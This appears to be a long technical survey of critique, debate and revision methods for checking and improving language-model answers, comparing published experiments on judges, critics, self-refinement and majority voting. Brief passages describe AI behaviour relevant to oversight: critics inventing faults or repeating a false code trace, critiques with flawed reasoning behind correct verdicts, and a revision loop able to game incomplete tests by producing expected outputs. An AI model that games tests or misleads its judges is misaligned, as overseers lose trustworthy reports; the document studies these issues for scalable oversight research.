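A model that has to write a critique may invent a fault. Saunders and colleagues trained models that had to critique even a perfect answer, so they also trained the same models to estimate whether an answer had any flaws and whether a critique was valid. A pipeline can use the first estimate to decide whether to request a critique and the second to decide whether to show the critique to the judge.

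Asking for longer critiques should turn up more real faults, but also more invented ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a search method that lets a team adjust this balance. Their critic, CriticGPT, highlights the parts of an answer that it objects to. The method samples 28 critiques per answer and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

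A larger length modifier selects for critiques with more objections. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, and their default produced four highlights on average. The judge reads only one critique, but the pipeline spends compute generating and scoring all 28 samples.

The right length depends on how well the judge handles false claims. Suppose the next objection in a critique is real with probability *q*. If it is real, the judge catches a wrong answer that it would have accepted, which is worth *g*. If it is false, the judge believes it with probability *b* and rejects a correct answer, which does harm *h*. With *c* as the cost of writing and checking the objection, it is worth including when

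*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *b* × *h* + *c*

If an objection has a 30% chance of being real and *g* and *h* both equal 1, a judge that believes every objection faces an expected harm of 0.70 and an expected benefit of 0.30. If the judge instead rejects nine in ten false objections, the expected harm falls to 0.07. The net benefit is then 0.23, so the objection is worth including unless the effort of checking it outweighs that.

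### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the fullest test of whether critiques help a weaker judge. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model wrote an answer, then critiqued it and could agree or disagree with it. The weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were either 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests or 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

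The judge always saw the full task and the proposed answer, so the critic could help only by making the answer easier to assess. In several earlier debate experiments, the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not read, and part of the benefit may have come from those quotations.

The main baseline was consultancy, in which the answer's author argues for it and there is no critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages separate scores for correct and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong answer.

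| Author and critic | Judge | Tasks | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 points | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 points | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 13.5% | 13.5% |
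| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 13.3% | 14.9% |

The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a real gain of three to five points. In the first three rows, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

The drop looks smaller than it is because only about 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's programs were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong ones after consultancy and 33% after debate, and about 95% of the correct ones both times. The ratio of the acceptance rate for correct programs to that for wrong ones, *t*/*f*, therefore rose from about 1.6 to 2.9, which would nearly double the odds at the pipeline's precision ceiling.

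Opus 4.5 instead benefited by becoming less strict. When it saw only the answer, 21.0% of its verdicts were rejections of correct answers. After one critique, that share fell to 0.8%, while acceptances of wrong answers rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. A critic that agrees with an answer can evidently help too, if the judge would otherwise have rejected good work that it couldn't reproduce.

The critics objected to correct answers in 0.8% and 1.7% of cases on ARC-AGI-2, and in between 3.0% and 10.7% of cases on programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a judge can easily test a false rule against several example grids, whereas a faulty trace of a program looks convincing to a judge that isn't running the code. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The author pointed out the missing line,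 but the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that could run the program would have seen that it prints 3.

### Why two pairs gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critique improves the judge's verdict only if the critic classifies answers as correct or wrong more accurately than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

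Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained and failed in the two that didn't gain. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that advantage could not explain why only three gained.

To see whether the judges checked claims, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and record whether each judge did its own work, such as tracing the code or constructing a test. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairs did so 78% to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique. For the Qwen3-4B judge, the rate fell from 61% to 25%.

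A good critique doesn't always lead the judge to the right verdict. In one gpt-oss transcript, the program was wrong only when its input was zero, and the critic named that input. The judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero, although the code contained no such rule, and then approved the program with 99% confidence.

Five pairs are too few to establish the conditions as a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Because the conditions always held or failed together, it is unclear whether one alone would be enough. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so both conditions may just be signs of general ability. No person checked the AI reviewer's ratings, but a few misread transcripts could not explain a fall from 67% to 16%.

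The gain also depends on how well the judge does without help. When the researchers removed instructions that told the Qwen3.5-35B judge to be sceptical of the author, its consultancy score improved and the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using Qwen3.5-122B as the judge with the original instructions reduced the advantage to 3.3 points. With both changes, the advantage was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout. Rewriting the judge's instructions takes almost no compute, so a team should try that before spending compute on critiques. It should also test the result, because the simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

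Faulty answer keys can make a good critic look harmful. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false positive rate from 30% to 90%. The researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions and bad tests, and their later review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. One task required a series from a start date to an end date, inclusive, but its test expected nine entries for 1 to 10 January. Judges who approved the sensible ten-entry solution were therefore marked wrong.

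### One critique or a full debate

In the full debate, the critic gave a first assessment, and then the author and the critic each gave two rounds of speeches. Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version in which the judge read only the answer and that first assessment. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of tasks. The table shows the judge's error rate and the cost per task, excluding the cost of writing the original answer.

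| What the judge reads | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Opus 4.6 and 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.7%, $0.016 | 24.2%, $0.06 | 37.0%, $0.43 |
| Answer and author's defence | 19.5%, $0.035 | 19.2%, $0.22 | 30.3%, $1.48 |
| Answer and one critique | 11.3%, $0.021 | 9.2%, $0.13 | 20.0%, $0.76 |
| Full debate | 12.1%, $0.059 | 8.3%, $0.49 | 19.3%, $1.55 |

One critique used less compute than the author's defence and prevented many more errors. The full debate used two to four times as much compute as one critique and changed the error rate by less than a percentage point. These results are about judging finished answers. Elasky and colleagues did not train models on the verdicts, and they note that rebuttals could still be useful as training material.

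A critique doesn't seem to help merely by giving the judge more to read. In a preliminary test on programming problems, the researchers added a second author, who wrote and defended a separate answer. The larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance, and the smaller judge's fell from 0.694 to 0.638. Neither author had any reason to look for faults in the other's program.

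A more useful comparison would be between a critique and a second verdict from the judge. According to the table, adding a critique used between a third of the compute of a judge call and slightly more than a full call, so a team could have run the judge again with a similar amount. The experiment didn't include that option, or one in which the judge saw whether the critic agreed but not the critic's reasons. It therefore can't show how much of the gain came from a checkable claim and how much from a better model's opinion.

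Some evidence suggests that the critic's opinion mattered a lot. The critic's own verdicts were wrong on 10.7%, 9.1% and 21.9% of tasks in the three successful pairs, almost the same as the judge's error rates after it read one critique. A team that trusts the critic could use its verdict and save the compute spent on the judge. The judge is worth running when the critic can't be trusted to decide alone, for example because it is the same model as the author and may miss the same errors or defend its own work.

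The critic does not need to be a larger model than the judge. When Qwen3.5-122B judged programs it had written, one critique from the same model raised its macro-F1 from 0.801 to 0.847. Some of that improvement may come just from a second pass over the program.

### Sampling many critiques of one answer

A pipeline can also sample several critiques of the same answer and combine their verdicts. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained 14-billion-parameter critics for mathematics and sampled up to 64 critiques of each solution. Using 64 critiques instead of one improved the critic's judgements by about 4% on problems from AIME 2025, and by less on a larger set of olympiad problems.

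That is a small improvement for the compute used. After training, critiques averaged about 3,500 tokens for one version of the critic and 8,000 for the other, so 64 critiques take about 224,000 or 512,000 tokens per solution. Like any repeated check, combining critiques also doesn't correct mistakes that the critic makes consistently.

Giving each candidate one critique was a much better use of compute. Tang and colleagues had the critic remove the solutions it classified as wrong, then took a majority vote among the rest. With the stronger of their two generators, a plain vote on AIME 2025 was right 61.6% of the time with 8 candidates and 62.0% with 64. Filtering raised these figures to 65.2% and 68.1%. Eight filtered candidates therefore beat 64 unfiltered ones by 3.2 points, or about one problem in a set of 30. They also use less compute as long as a critique takes less than seven times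 as much as a solution. With the weaker generator, filtering 64 candidates added only 1.1 points.

The critic also helped check a larger model. With 32 candidates from QwQ-32B, filtering by the 14-billion-parameter critic beat a plain vote by 1.5 points and beat filtering by QwQ itself by 1.1 points. These differences are small and come from the same 30 problems, but they suggest that training for criticism can partly make up for a critic's smaller size.

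A critic can judge solutions accurately and still write poor critiques. Before the final stage of training, one of the critics judged solutions correctly 80.6% of the time, but Tang and colleagues found that it often reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning. That does little harm if the pipeline uses only the verdict, but if another judge or a person has to act on the critique, the team needs to measure its quality separately.

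### Paying people to write critiques

Reward models that write critiques have the same weakness, because most of their training rewards only the final choice. A model that guesses which of two responses is better will be right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came with the correct guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. When the models chose correctly, their critiques still missed the main points 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

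Training can correct this by rewarding a model for making the same main points as a human critic. Human critiques are expensive, so most preference datasets have few or none. Wang and colleagues trained a helper model on the examples with human critiques to predict the reward for the others. When they kept updating the helper during training, the reward model did about as well as one that had human critiques for every example. The extra work made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

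Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested how many human critiques a team needs. Their helper reads two responses and lists up to five points that a good critique should make. It then marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's critique. If *m* points are covered, *u* are missing and *e* are wrong, the critique scores

2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Covering three points and omitting two scores 0.75, while covering three and getting two wrong scores 0.60, so the training penalises a false claim more than an omission. The reward model receives this credit only when it also picks the right response.

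The training data contained 60,000 pairs of responses, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The average score across seven benchmarks was 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model, up from 65.9% when training used only the final choice, and 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter model, up from 67.4%. The helper is not needed after training, so the method adds almost no compute to each verdict.

Li and colleagues then repeated the training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques, keeping the same 60,000 pairs. Benchmark scores and critique quality improved even with a small number of critiques and were still improving at 12,000, so the experiment doesn't show when a team should stop buying more.

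How the team uses the critiques matters at least as much as how many it has. When Li and colleagues applied the new reward only to the 12,000 pairs that had human critiques, the larger model averaged 67.4% on the benchmarks, no better than without critiques. Wang and colleagues found that a similar shortcut did worse than ignoring the critiques. A team that can't extend the critiques to the rest of its data may gain nothing from paying for them.

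Both studies used human critiques from HelpSteer3, an open dataset, and both found gains on other kinds of data. A team could start with those critiques, then buy a few thousand about its own tasks, and keep buying only while its reward model's choices improve enough to justify the price. This may be worthwhile even for work without an answer key. The 12-billion-parameter model from Li and colleagues gained about three points on two benchmarks of writing quality, although these measure only whether the model prefers the same text as human readers.

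## Does revising an answer beat drawing a new one?

Revising an answer usually beats drawing a new one if the model receives new information between drafts, such as which test its program failed. If the only feedback is the model's own critique, using the same compute to generate several separate answers and take a vote usually works better.

### Three rewrites or seven new answers

The best-known form of refinement is Self-Refine, a loop that Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model writes an answer, criticises it, and uses the critique to rewrite it, then repeats the last two steps for a set number of rounds. The same model does every step, without extra training. Researchers at Anthropic had used a similar loop the year before to produce training data, in a method called Constitutional AI. Their model criticised its own replies to harmful requests against a list of written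 principles and rewrote them, and the researchers then trained a model on the rewritten replies.

A first draft and three rounds of revision take seven calls to the model, because each round needs a critique and a rewrite. The same seven calls could produce seven separate answers, so revision should be compared with those as well as with the first draft. On a question that a model gets right 60% of the time, a majority vote over seven independent answers is right 71% of the time, even if all the wrong answers agree. Three rounds of revision would have to raise accuracy by more than 11 percentage points to do better.

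A rewrite can also make an answer worse. Suppose a share *p* of drafts is correct, and a rewrite repairs a share *r* of the wrong drafts and spoils a share *b* of the correct ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *b*

If rewriting fixes 20% of wrong drafts and breaks 3% of correct ones, it raises accuracy by 8.5 percentage points when half the drafts are correct. When 90% are correct, it lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, because correct drafts outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

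The rates *r* and *b* depend on the question. In 2024, Snell and colleagues reported that a model with extra training in revising did best on easy MATH questions with successive revisions, and on harder ones with a mixture of revisions and fresh answers. A plausible explanation is that wrong answers to easy questions often contain small slips that a rewrite can correct, while wrong answers to hard questions may follow the wrong approach from the start, so a fresh attempt has a better chance of finding another one.

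### Rewriting without new information

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared majority voting with seven other methods at equal numbers of generated tokens. The seven included a single answer, Self-Refine, a debate between three copies of the model, and Reflexion, in which a model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Only four of the seven methods ran on the largest model, so there were 36 comparisons in all.

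None of the methods reliably beat voting in any comparison. Ten comparisons came out reliably worse, and in all ten the model was judging or rewriting its own work. Only two of the ten remain after a stricter correction for running 36 tests at once. With 150 questions, the experiment could usually detect only differences of five or six points, so revision might still have a small benefit that it missed. The direction was consistent, though. Self-Refine with three rounds fell below voting in all six settings:

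| Model | Questions | Single answer | Self-Refine | Vote using the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

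In five of the six settings, Self-Refine got exactly as many questions right as a single answer did, while using about five or six times as many tokens. The rewrites either changed hardly any final answers or made as many correct answers wrong as they fixed.

Larger models did not close the gap. A model with 7 billion parameters was nearly as accurate when it picked the best of its own eight answers as when votes were counted among them, but Self-Refine was still 3.6 and 6.3 points behind voting on the two sets of questions. A version of Reflexion that always retried was 5.5 and 10.1 points behind.

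Part of the deficit on MATH-500 comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut some solutions short. This hurts a method that returns a single answer more than a vote, which can still succeed with a few answers unfinished. On the 109 questions where every method gave a readable answer, Self-Refine's deficit with the 7-billion-parameter model shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5, which could be due to chance. However, counting only generated tokens favours revision, because the model also has to read the earlier text for every critique and rewrite.

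The original version of Reflexion retries only when the model labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled all 300 of its answers correct, so it never retried and used about as many tokens as generating a single answer. This low token use made Reflexion look like one of the better methods. A team that has a model's own labels trigger revision should therefore record how often the model revises.

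Mirzaei tested only small models, and only on mathematics. Larger models may be better at finding their own mistakes, and an essay has more to improve than a single number does.

### The same comparison with stronger models

Separate attempts also did better than refinement in an experiment with much stronger models, except when the models received test results. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each method had five attempts at a task. The attempts were independent in parallel sampling, while in refinement each attempt after the first started from a summary of the previous one.

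In the condition without tests, the model chose the best of its five attempts under parallel sampling and succeeded on 72.3% of tasks, averaged over the three models. Refinement returned the last attempt and succeeded on 69.3%, little better than the 68.2% for a single attempt. Parallel sampling beat refinement with all three models. With GPT-5.4, refinement lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 73.0%, while parallel sampling raised it to 79.2%.

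In the other condition, the agent learned after each attempt whether it had passed the task's tests. Refinement then solved 87.1% of tasks within five attempts, compared with 82.0% for parallel sampling, and the order was again the same for all three models. The paper also reports 76.9% for refinement, which is apparently the success rate of a single attempt. The five-attempt figure is the relevant one because a pipeline with tests can keep any attempt that passes.

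This is the clearest evidence that whether revising beats resampling depends on the feedback, because the models, tasks and number of attempts stayed the same. The differences are only three to five tasks out of 89, although each result averages two runs. The comparison also didn't equalize the number of tokens each method used. Without tests, refinement was at a further disadvantage because it always returned its last attempt. A judge that could choose any of the five attempts might have avoided some harmful revisions.

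The tests in this experiment also determined the final score. A developer with a new task may have few or no tests, which is closer to the condition in which sampling won.

### Revising from test failures

*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports a larger advantage for revision on programming tasks. Li and Shi gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard tasks and compared two ways to spend a fixed number of tokens. Best-of-N generated separate programs and used the task's tests to pick one that passed, if any did, so its selection was perfect by the standard of those tests. In the revision loop, the model wrote a program and ran the tests, then turned any failures into a list of faults and rewrote the program.

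With 1,000 tokens per task, best-of-N solved 80.0% of tasks and revision solved 62.2%, probably because the budget left few tokens for a second draft. With 5,000 tokens, revision solved 91.1% and best-of-N solved 77.8%. With 20,000, revision solved all fifteen tasks in each of three runs, while best-of-N solved 86.7%, or thirteen tasks.

Li and Shi attribute the difference to the information from a failed test, which shows the input, the expected output and the actual output. In their successful runs, the first program typically mishandled an unusual case, such as comparing two version numbers, and the next one fixed that part. The model doesn't have this information when it draws a fresh sample, and even a perfect selector can only return a program that the model has written.

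The gap is only two tasks, however, and best-of-N might have closed it with a larger budget, though it would have used far more tokens than revision. A single program averaged about 1,400 tokens in one run, so 20,000 tokens would allow around fourteen. Li and Shi do not state how many programs best-of-N drew or how random the sampling was. Brown and colleagues found that the share of programming problems solved by at least one sample could keep rising over thousands of samples.

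Revision also had more opportunity to exploit incomplete tests. Best-of-N used them only to choose among finished programs, while the reviser had access to the expected outputs and could write code to produce them. Scoring both methods on separate tests would show whether the revised programs were correct more generally.

Test results affected token use more than the number of tasks solved. In single runs with a smaller budget, a critic that only reread the code raised the number of correct programs from 10 to 13, and one with test results raised it from 11 to 14. The loop used about 2,600 tokens per task with test results and about 7,100 without them, because with the results the model didn't have to guess where the fault was.

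### Dividing tokens between writer and reviewer

Li and Shi also varied the share of a 10,000-token budget that went to the proposer, the model in its role as writer. The rest went to running the tests and reviewing the results. The pass rate never fell as the proposer's share rose:

| Proposer's share | Tasks solved out of 15 | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9,383 |
| 20% | 2 | 8,771 |
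| 25% | 6 | 7,485 |
| 33% | 10 | 4,845 |
| 40% | 12 | 4,025 or 4,388 |
| 50% | 14 | 2,697 |
| 80% | 14 | 3,101 |

The proposer's share of the budget also limited the length of each program it wrote, which may explain why the table makes writing look like a far better use of tokens than reviewing. The arrangements with the smallest proposer shares used almost the whole budget and solved almost nothing, whereas the successful ones needed only about 3,000 tokens. Most likely, the limit cut programs off before they were complete, so they failed their tests and the loop kept trying. Li and Shi do not report how many programs were incomplete, so this is an inference.

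If it is right, the sweep mainly shows that a model needs enough budget to finish its program. Raising the proposer's share from 50% to 80% did not change the number of tasks solved. With fifteen tasks, each is worth 6.7 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

The sweep can't show whether revising beats resampling, because the proposer's token budget covered both first drafts and rewrites. Li and Shi conclude from it that extra compute is better spent on more samples than on deeper revision, but none of the nine arrangements tested that choice. A better experiment would give every program enough tokens to finish and vary only the number of fresh starts and rewrites.

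### When sampling has a poor selector

Sampling can also lose because its selector is too weak. Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, studied models that translate questions into Cypher, a language for searching graph databases. Their loop runs each query and rewrites it if the database returns an error or no data. They compared this with sampling up to three queries and keeping the first that returned any data. The scores, which have a maximum of 1, measure how closely the returned data match the reference data.

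| Model | Single query | Best of three | Revision loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.418 | 0.373 | 0.438 |
| GPT-4o | 0.527 | 0.467 | 0.542 |

Three attempts did worse than one. The selector accepted any query that returned data, right or wrong, so it usually stopped at the first. On average, it tried only 1.37 of the three allowed queries with one model and 1.16 with the other. The samples were also drawn at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, while the single query came from the most predictable setting. The lower scores may therefore come mostly from the temperature. Prokopiou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two effects.

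The loop relied on the same weak signal. It got data back for an average of 91.7% of failed queries across six models, but the data exactly matched the reference for only about 21% of the queries it rewrote. For 12% of the rewritten queries, the correct result was no data. Rewriting such a query until it returns something can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which still gets full marks under the benchmark's scoring rule.

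When the model received the database's raw error message, 19.9% of its rewritten queries were exact matches. Having a model turn the error into detailed advice raised this only to 20.9% and barely changed the overall score. If a failed check already shows what went wrong, a team can probably skip the written critique and save that compute.

The loop also skips revision when the first query returns data. Depending on the model, between 53% and 97% of queries were not revised and took a single model call. This keeps average compute use low, but wrong queries that return data are left uncorrected.

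### Proofs and slides

The voting method that beat Self-Refine can't be used for mathematical proofs, so the alternative to revising a proof is to write new ones and use a verifier to choose among them. DeepSeekMath-V2 does both, starting with 64 separate proofs and repeatedly rewriting the best.

Revision may work better than drawing a new answer on long proofs, because a single gap can ruin an otherwise sound argument. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and each has a 95% chance of being sound. Only about 8% of fresh proofs will be sound, but the average proof will have just 2.5 faulty steps. If a critique locates them, the model can keep the rest and rework only those steps. This advantage disappears if the whole approach is wrong, which is a reason to start from many different proofs.

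Checking can take up most of the compute in a revision loop. If each of DeepSeekMath-V2's 512 revised proofs per round gets the same 64 checks as the original proofs, a round needs 32,768 checks. The system's competition scores don't show whether 512 fresh proofs with the same checks would have done better. A team would learn much more about revision from that comparison than from another comparison with a single proof.

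Slides have no answer to vote on either, but software can measure some of their faults. Li and Shi used a tool that reads the exact position of every element on a slide and reports overlaps, misalignment and text that runs off the edge. Revising from these reports cut the average from 1.25 faults per slide deck task to 0.33. When a vision model reviewed screenshots of the slides instead, revision increased faults. The screenshots cropped out anything beyond the edge of the slide, so the model couldn't detect some of the worst problems.

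The same tool guided the revisions and scored the results, and Li and Shi did not check whether people preferred the revised slides. They also did not compare revision with sampling at equal compute. Producing revised slides took about 37,000 tokens per task, compared with about 10,000 for a single draft. With the same compute, a team could have generated three or four drafts and kept the one with the fewest measured faults.

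### Training a critic

A model that gains little from its own critiques may gain more from a specially trained critic. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train critics for mathematics. A separate model, the actor, writes an answer and then revises it in response to the critique.

Rewarding the critic only when the rewritten answer was correct did not work well. Some versions of this reward produced critics that were too cautious, so the actor left wrong answers unchanged. Another produced critics that pushed for changes that made correct answers wrong. Training improved either *r* or *b* in the formula above at the expense of the other. Xi and colleagues therefore first rewarded the critic for judging correctly whether an answer was right, then added a reward for successful rewrites while keeping some of the reward for correct judgements.

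With a 7-billion-parameter actor and a critic trained by reinforcement learning, one critique and rewrite raised accuracy on MATH from 45.7% to 58.4% and on GSM8K from 75.7% to 87.7%. With a critic trained only on example critiques, accuracy reached 51.8% and 78.8%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the reinforcement-trained critic raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.8%, while the other critic lowered it to 59.5%.

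Those gains come from comparing one model call with three, so on their own they don't show that revision is the better use of compute. Xi and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, counting each chain of answer, critique and rewrite as three samples. On MATH, a vote over K rewritten answers was more accurate than a vote over 3K fresh ones. This comparison accounts for the critic's calls, but not for differences in length or the tokens that the critic and actor read.

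The comparison leaves out the compute used for one-off training. The critic went through up to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with an answer key, and the actor first learned to revise from 12,000 examples. The trained critic also raised the 7-billion-parameter actor's scores on two sets of mathematics questions outside its training data, from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, which has simple word problems, but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA, which has university-level questions.

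### Weak critics for strong models

A critic might also help a model stronger than itself, since pointing out a missing condition can be easier than solving the problem. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise answers by the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, which then rewrote them. They used questions from GPQA and instructions from IFEval with checkable requirements such as a minimum length. For AIME problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model criticised an 8-billion-parameter one.

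Jin and colleagues report higher coverage with critiques in most of their comparisons, but they compare equal numbers of chains and fresh answers. Each chain calls the strong model twice, once for the draft and once for the rewrite, and the weak critic once. Rearranging their results by the number of strong-model calls gives a different picture. The table shows coverage:

| Strong-model calls | GPQA, fresh | GPQA, critiqued | IFEval, fresh | IFEval, critiqued | AIME, fresh | AIME, critiqued |
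|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 72.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 66.7% | 72.3% | 79.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 77.3% | 75.5% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| 16 | 83.8% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

By this count, critiques help clearly on IFEval, help on GPQA only with 16 calls, and never help on AIME. The table leaves out the critic's compute. If a critique is as long as an answer, the small Phi-4 model adds about a quarter of a strong-model call to each chain. But the critiqued columns count only rewritten answers, so a pipeline that also kept the first drafts would have somewhat higher coverage.

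Coverage is also a poor measure for GPQA, because its questions have four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 99% of the time. A critique that merely made the model change its answers more often could therefore raise coverage without making any answer more likely to be correct.

The results on IFEval are more convincing, but it is unclear how much the critic contributed. Jin and colleagues gave the strong model critiques that had earlier turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With 16 strong-model calls, coverage was still 85.2%, compared with 77.8% for fresh answers. Much of the gain may come from a second chance to check the instructions. Having the strong model rewrite its answer without a critique would show how much, but the experiment didn't include that test.

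A team can also use critiques to train the strong model, so that it needs no critic afterwards. Jin and colleagues kept the critiques that led to a correct rewrite and met a standard of usefulness. They then trained the strong model to respond without a critique as it would have with one. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. The method still needs a way to recognise correct rewrites, and the 68.7% figure comes from the same questions the researchers used to monitor training.

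### When a rewrite changes nothing

A pipeline can switch between revising answers and sampling new ones as it runs. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) starts with four answers and rewrites each one until the text stops changing. The prompt tells the model to copy the answer exactly if it needs no correction. The model always picks its most likely next token, so once a rewrite is identical to its input, all further rewrites would be identical too. The pipeline then keeps that answer as a vote and starts a new one in its place. When the compute runs out, the pipeline returns the most common answer.

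Detecting a copy takes little time because the model can process a block of existing tokens at once and compare them with the tokens it would have written. With blocks of 32, copying a 512-token answer takes 17 passes through the model instead of 513. Both methods use about the same number of FLOPs, so using blocks reduces latency but not compute.

Revision can overturn a wrong majority, as it did on a MATH-500 problem about identifying the curve (*x*/2 − 3)² + *y*² = 10. The curve is an ellipse, but "circle" won a plain vote 34 to 27. In the combined method, one answer stayed at "circle" through two rewrites, changed to "ellipse" in the third, and did not change in the fourth. A fixed limit of two rewrites would have left that answer wrong. The final vote was 13 to 5 for "ellipse".

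Such cases were not common enough for the method to beat majority voting overall. At equal FLOPs, it tied with voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. Revision left it with far fewer answers to vote on, about 16 per question on MATH-500 compared with about 97 for plain voting.

Starting new answers was still better than continuing to rewrite the old ones. On MATH-500, the method reached 84.6%, compared with 81.5% for a version that stopped once its four answers had settled. That version used less than half the compute, which also shows how soon revision stops helping. About half of all first rewrites were exact copies.

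The method did save time on part of MATH-500, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question on one chip, compared with 176.5 seconds for voting at the same accuracy. Voting was slower because many of its answers were generated one after another. With enough chips to generate them all at once, voting would probably be faster.

The balance of repaired and spoiled answers predicted which method would win. Bilal and colleagues subtracted the number of spoiled answers from the number of repaired ones and divided the result by the number of rewrites, which gives the change in accuracy per rewrite from the formula above. Their method beat voting by 1.3 points on average where this rate was above 0.25%, but lost by 8.7 points where it was negative. On reasoning puzzles from LiveBench, voting won with all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

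Some apparent repairs corrected an answer's format rather than its reasoning. With a small Gemma model, the combined method beat voting by 7.0 to 14.5 points in two settings, mainly because rewriting put the final answer in the required format. Fewer than half of the model's first drafts used that format. A team should check for this problem before adding a revision step, because a clearer prompt or a more flexible answer parser might fix it with almost no extra compute.

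For this model, asking directly for a corrected solution was simpler and worked better than adding a separate critique before each rewrite. On MATH-500, the combined method corrected 663 wrong answers and made 357 correct ones wrong across all its runs. With a separate critique, it corrected 244 and made 258 wrong, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

Revising until a rewrite exactly copies the previous version may also take more compute than it needs to. When Bilal and colleagues instead drew a new answer as soon as a rewrite left the final answer unchanged, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and stayed within a point on MATH-500. The pipeline drew about twice as many answers this way because it no longer used compute on changes of wording. For essays and proofs, a pipeline would have to use the exact-copy test and let a verifier choose among the results.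 The researchers tested only questions with short answers.

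## Does a more expensive judge give a better training signal?

A more expensive judge helps training if it removes mistakes the model could learn to exploit. Otherwise, extra accuracy often helps little, because training averages over thousands of verdicts and random errors mostly cancel out. In several experiments from 2026, the judge that was more accurate on fixed examples, or used more compute, trained the worse model.

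### Ratio for selection, difference for training

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, often eight. It calculates each answer's advantage:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The training update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The updated generator writes the next batch, so over a training run the judge scores answers from hundreds of slightly different models.

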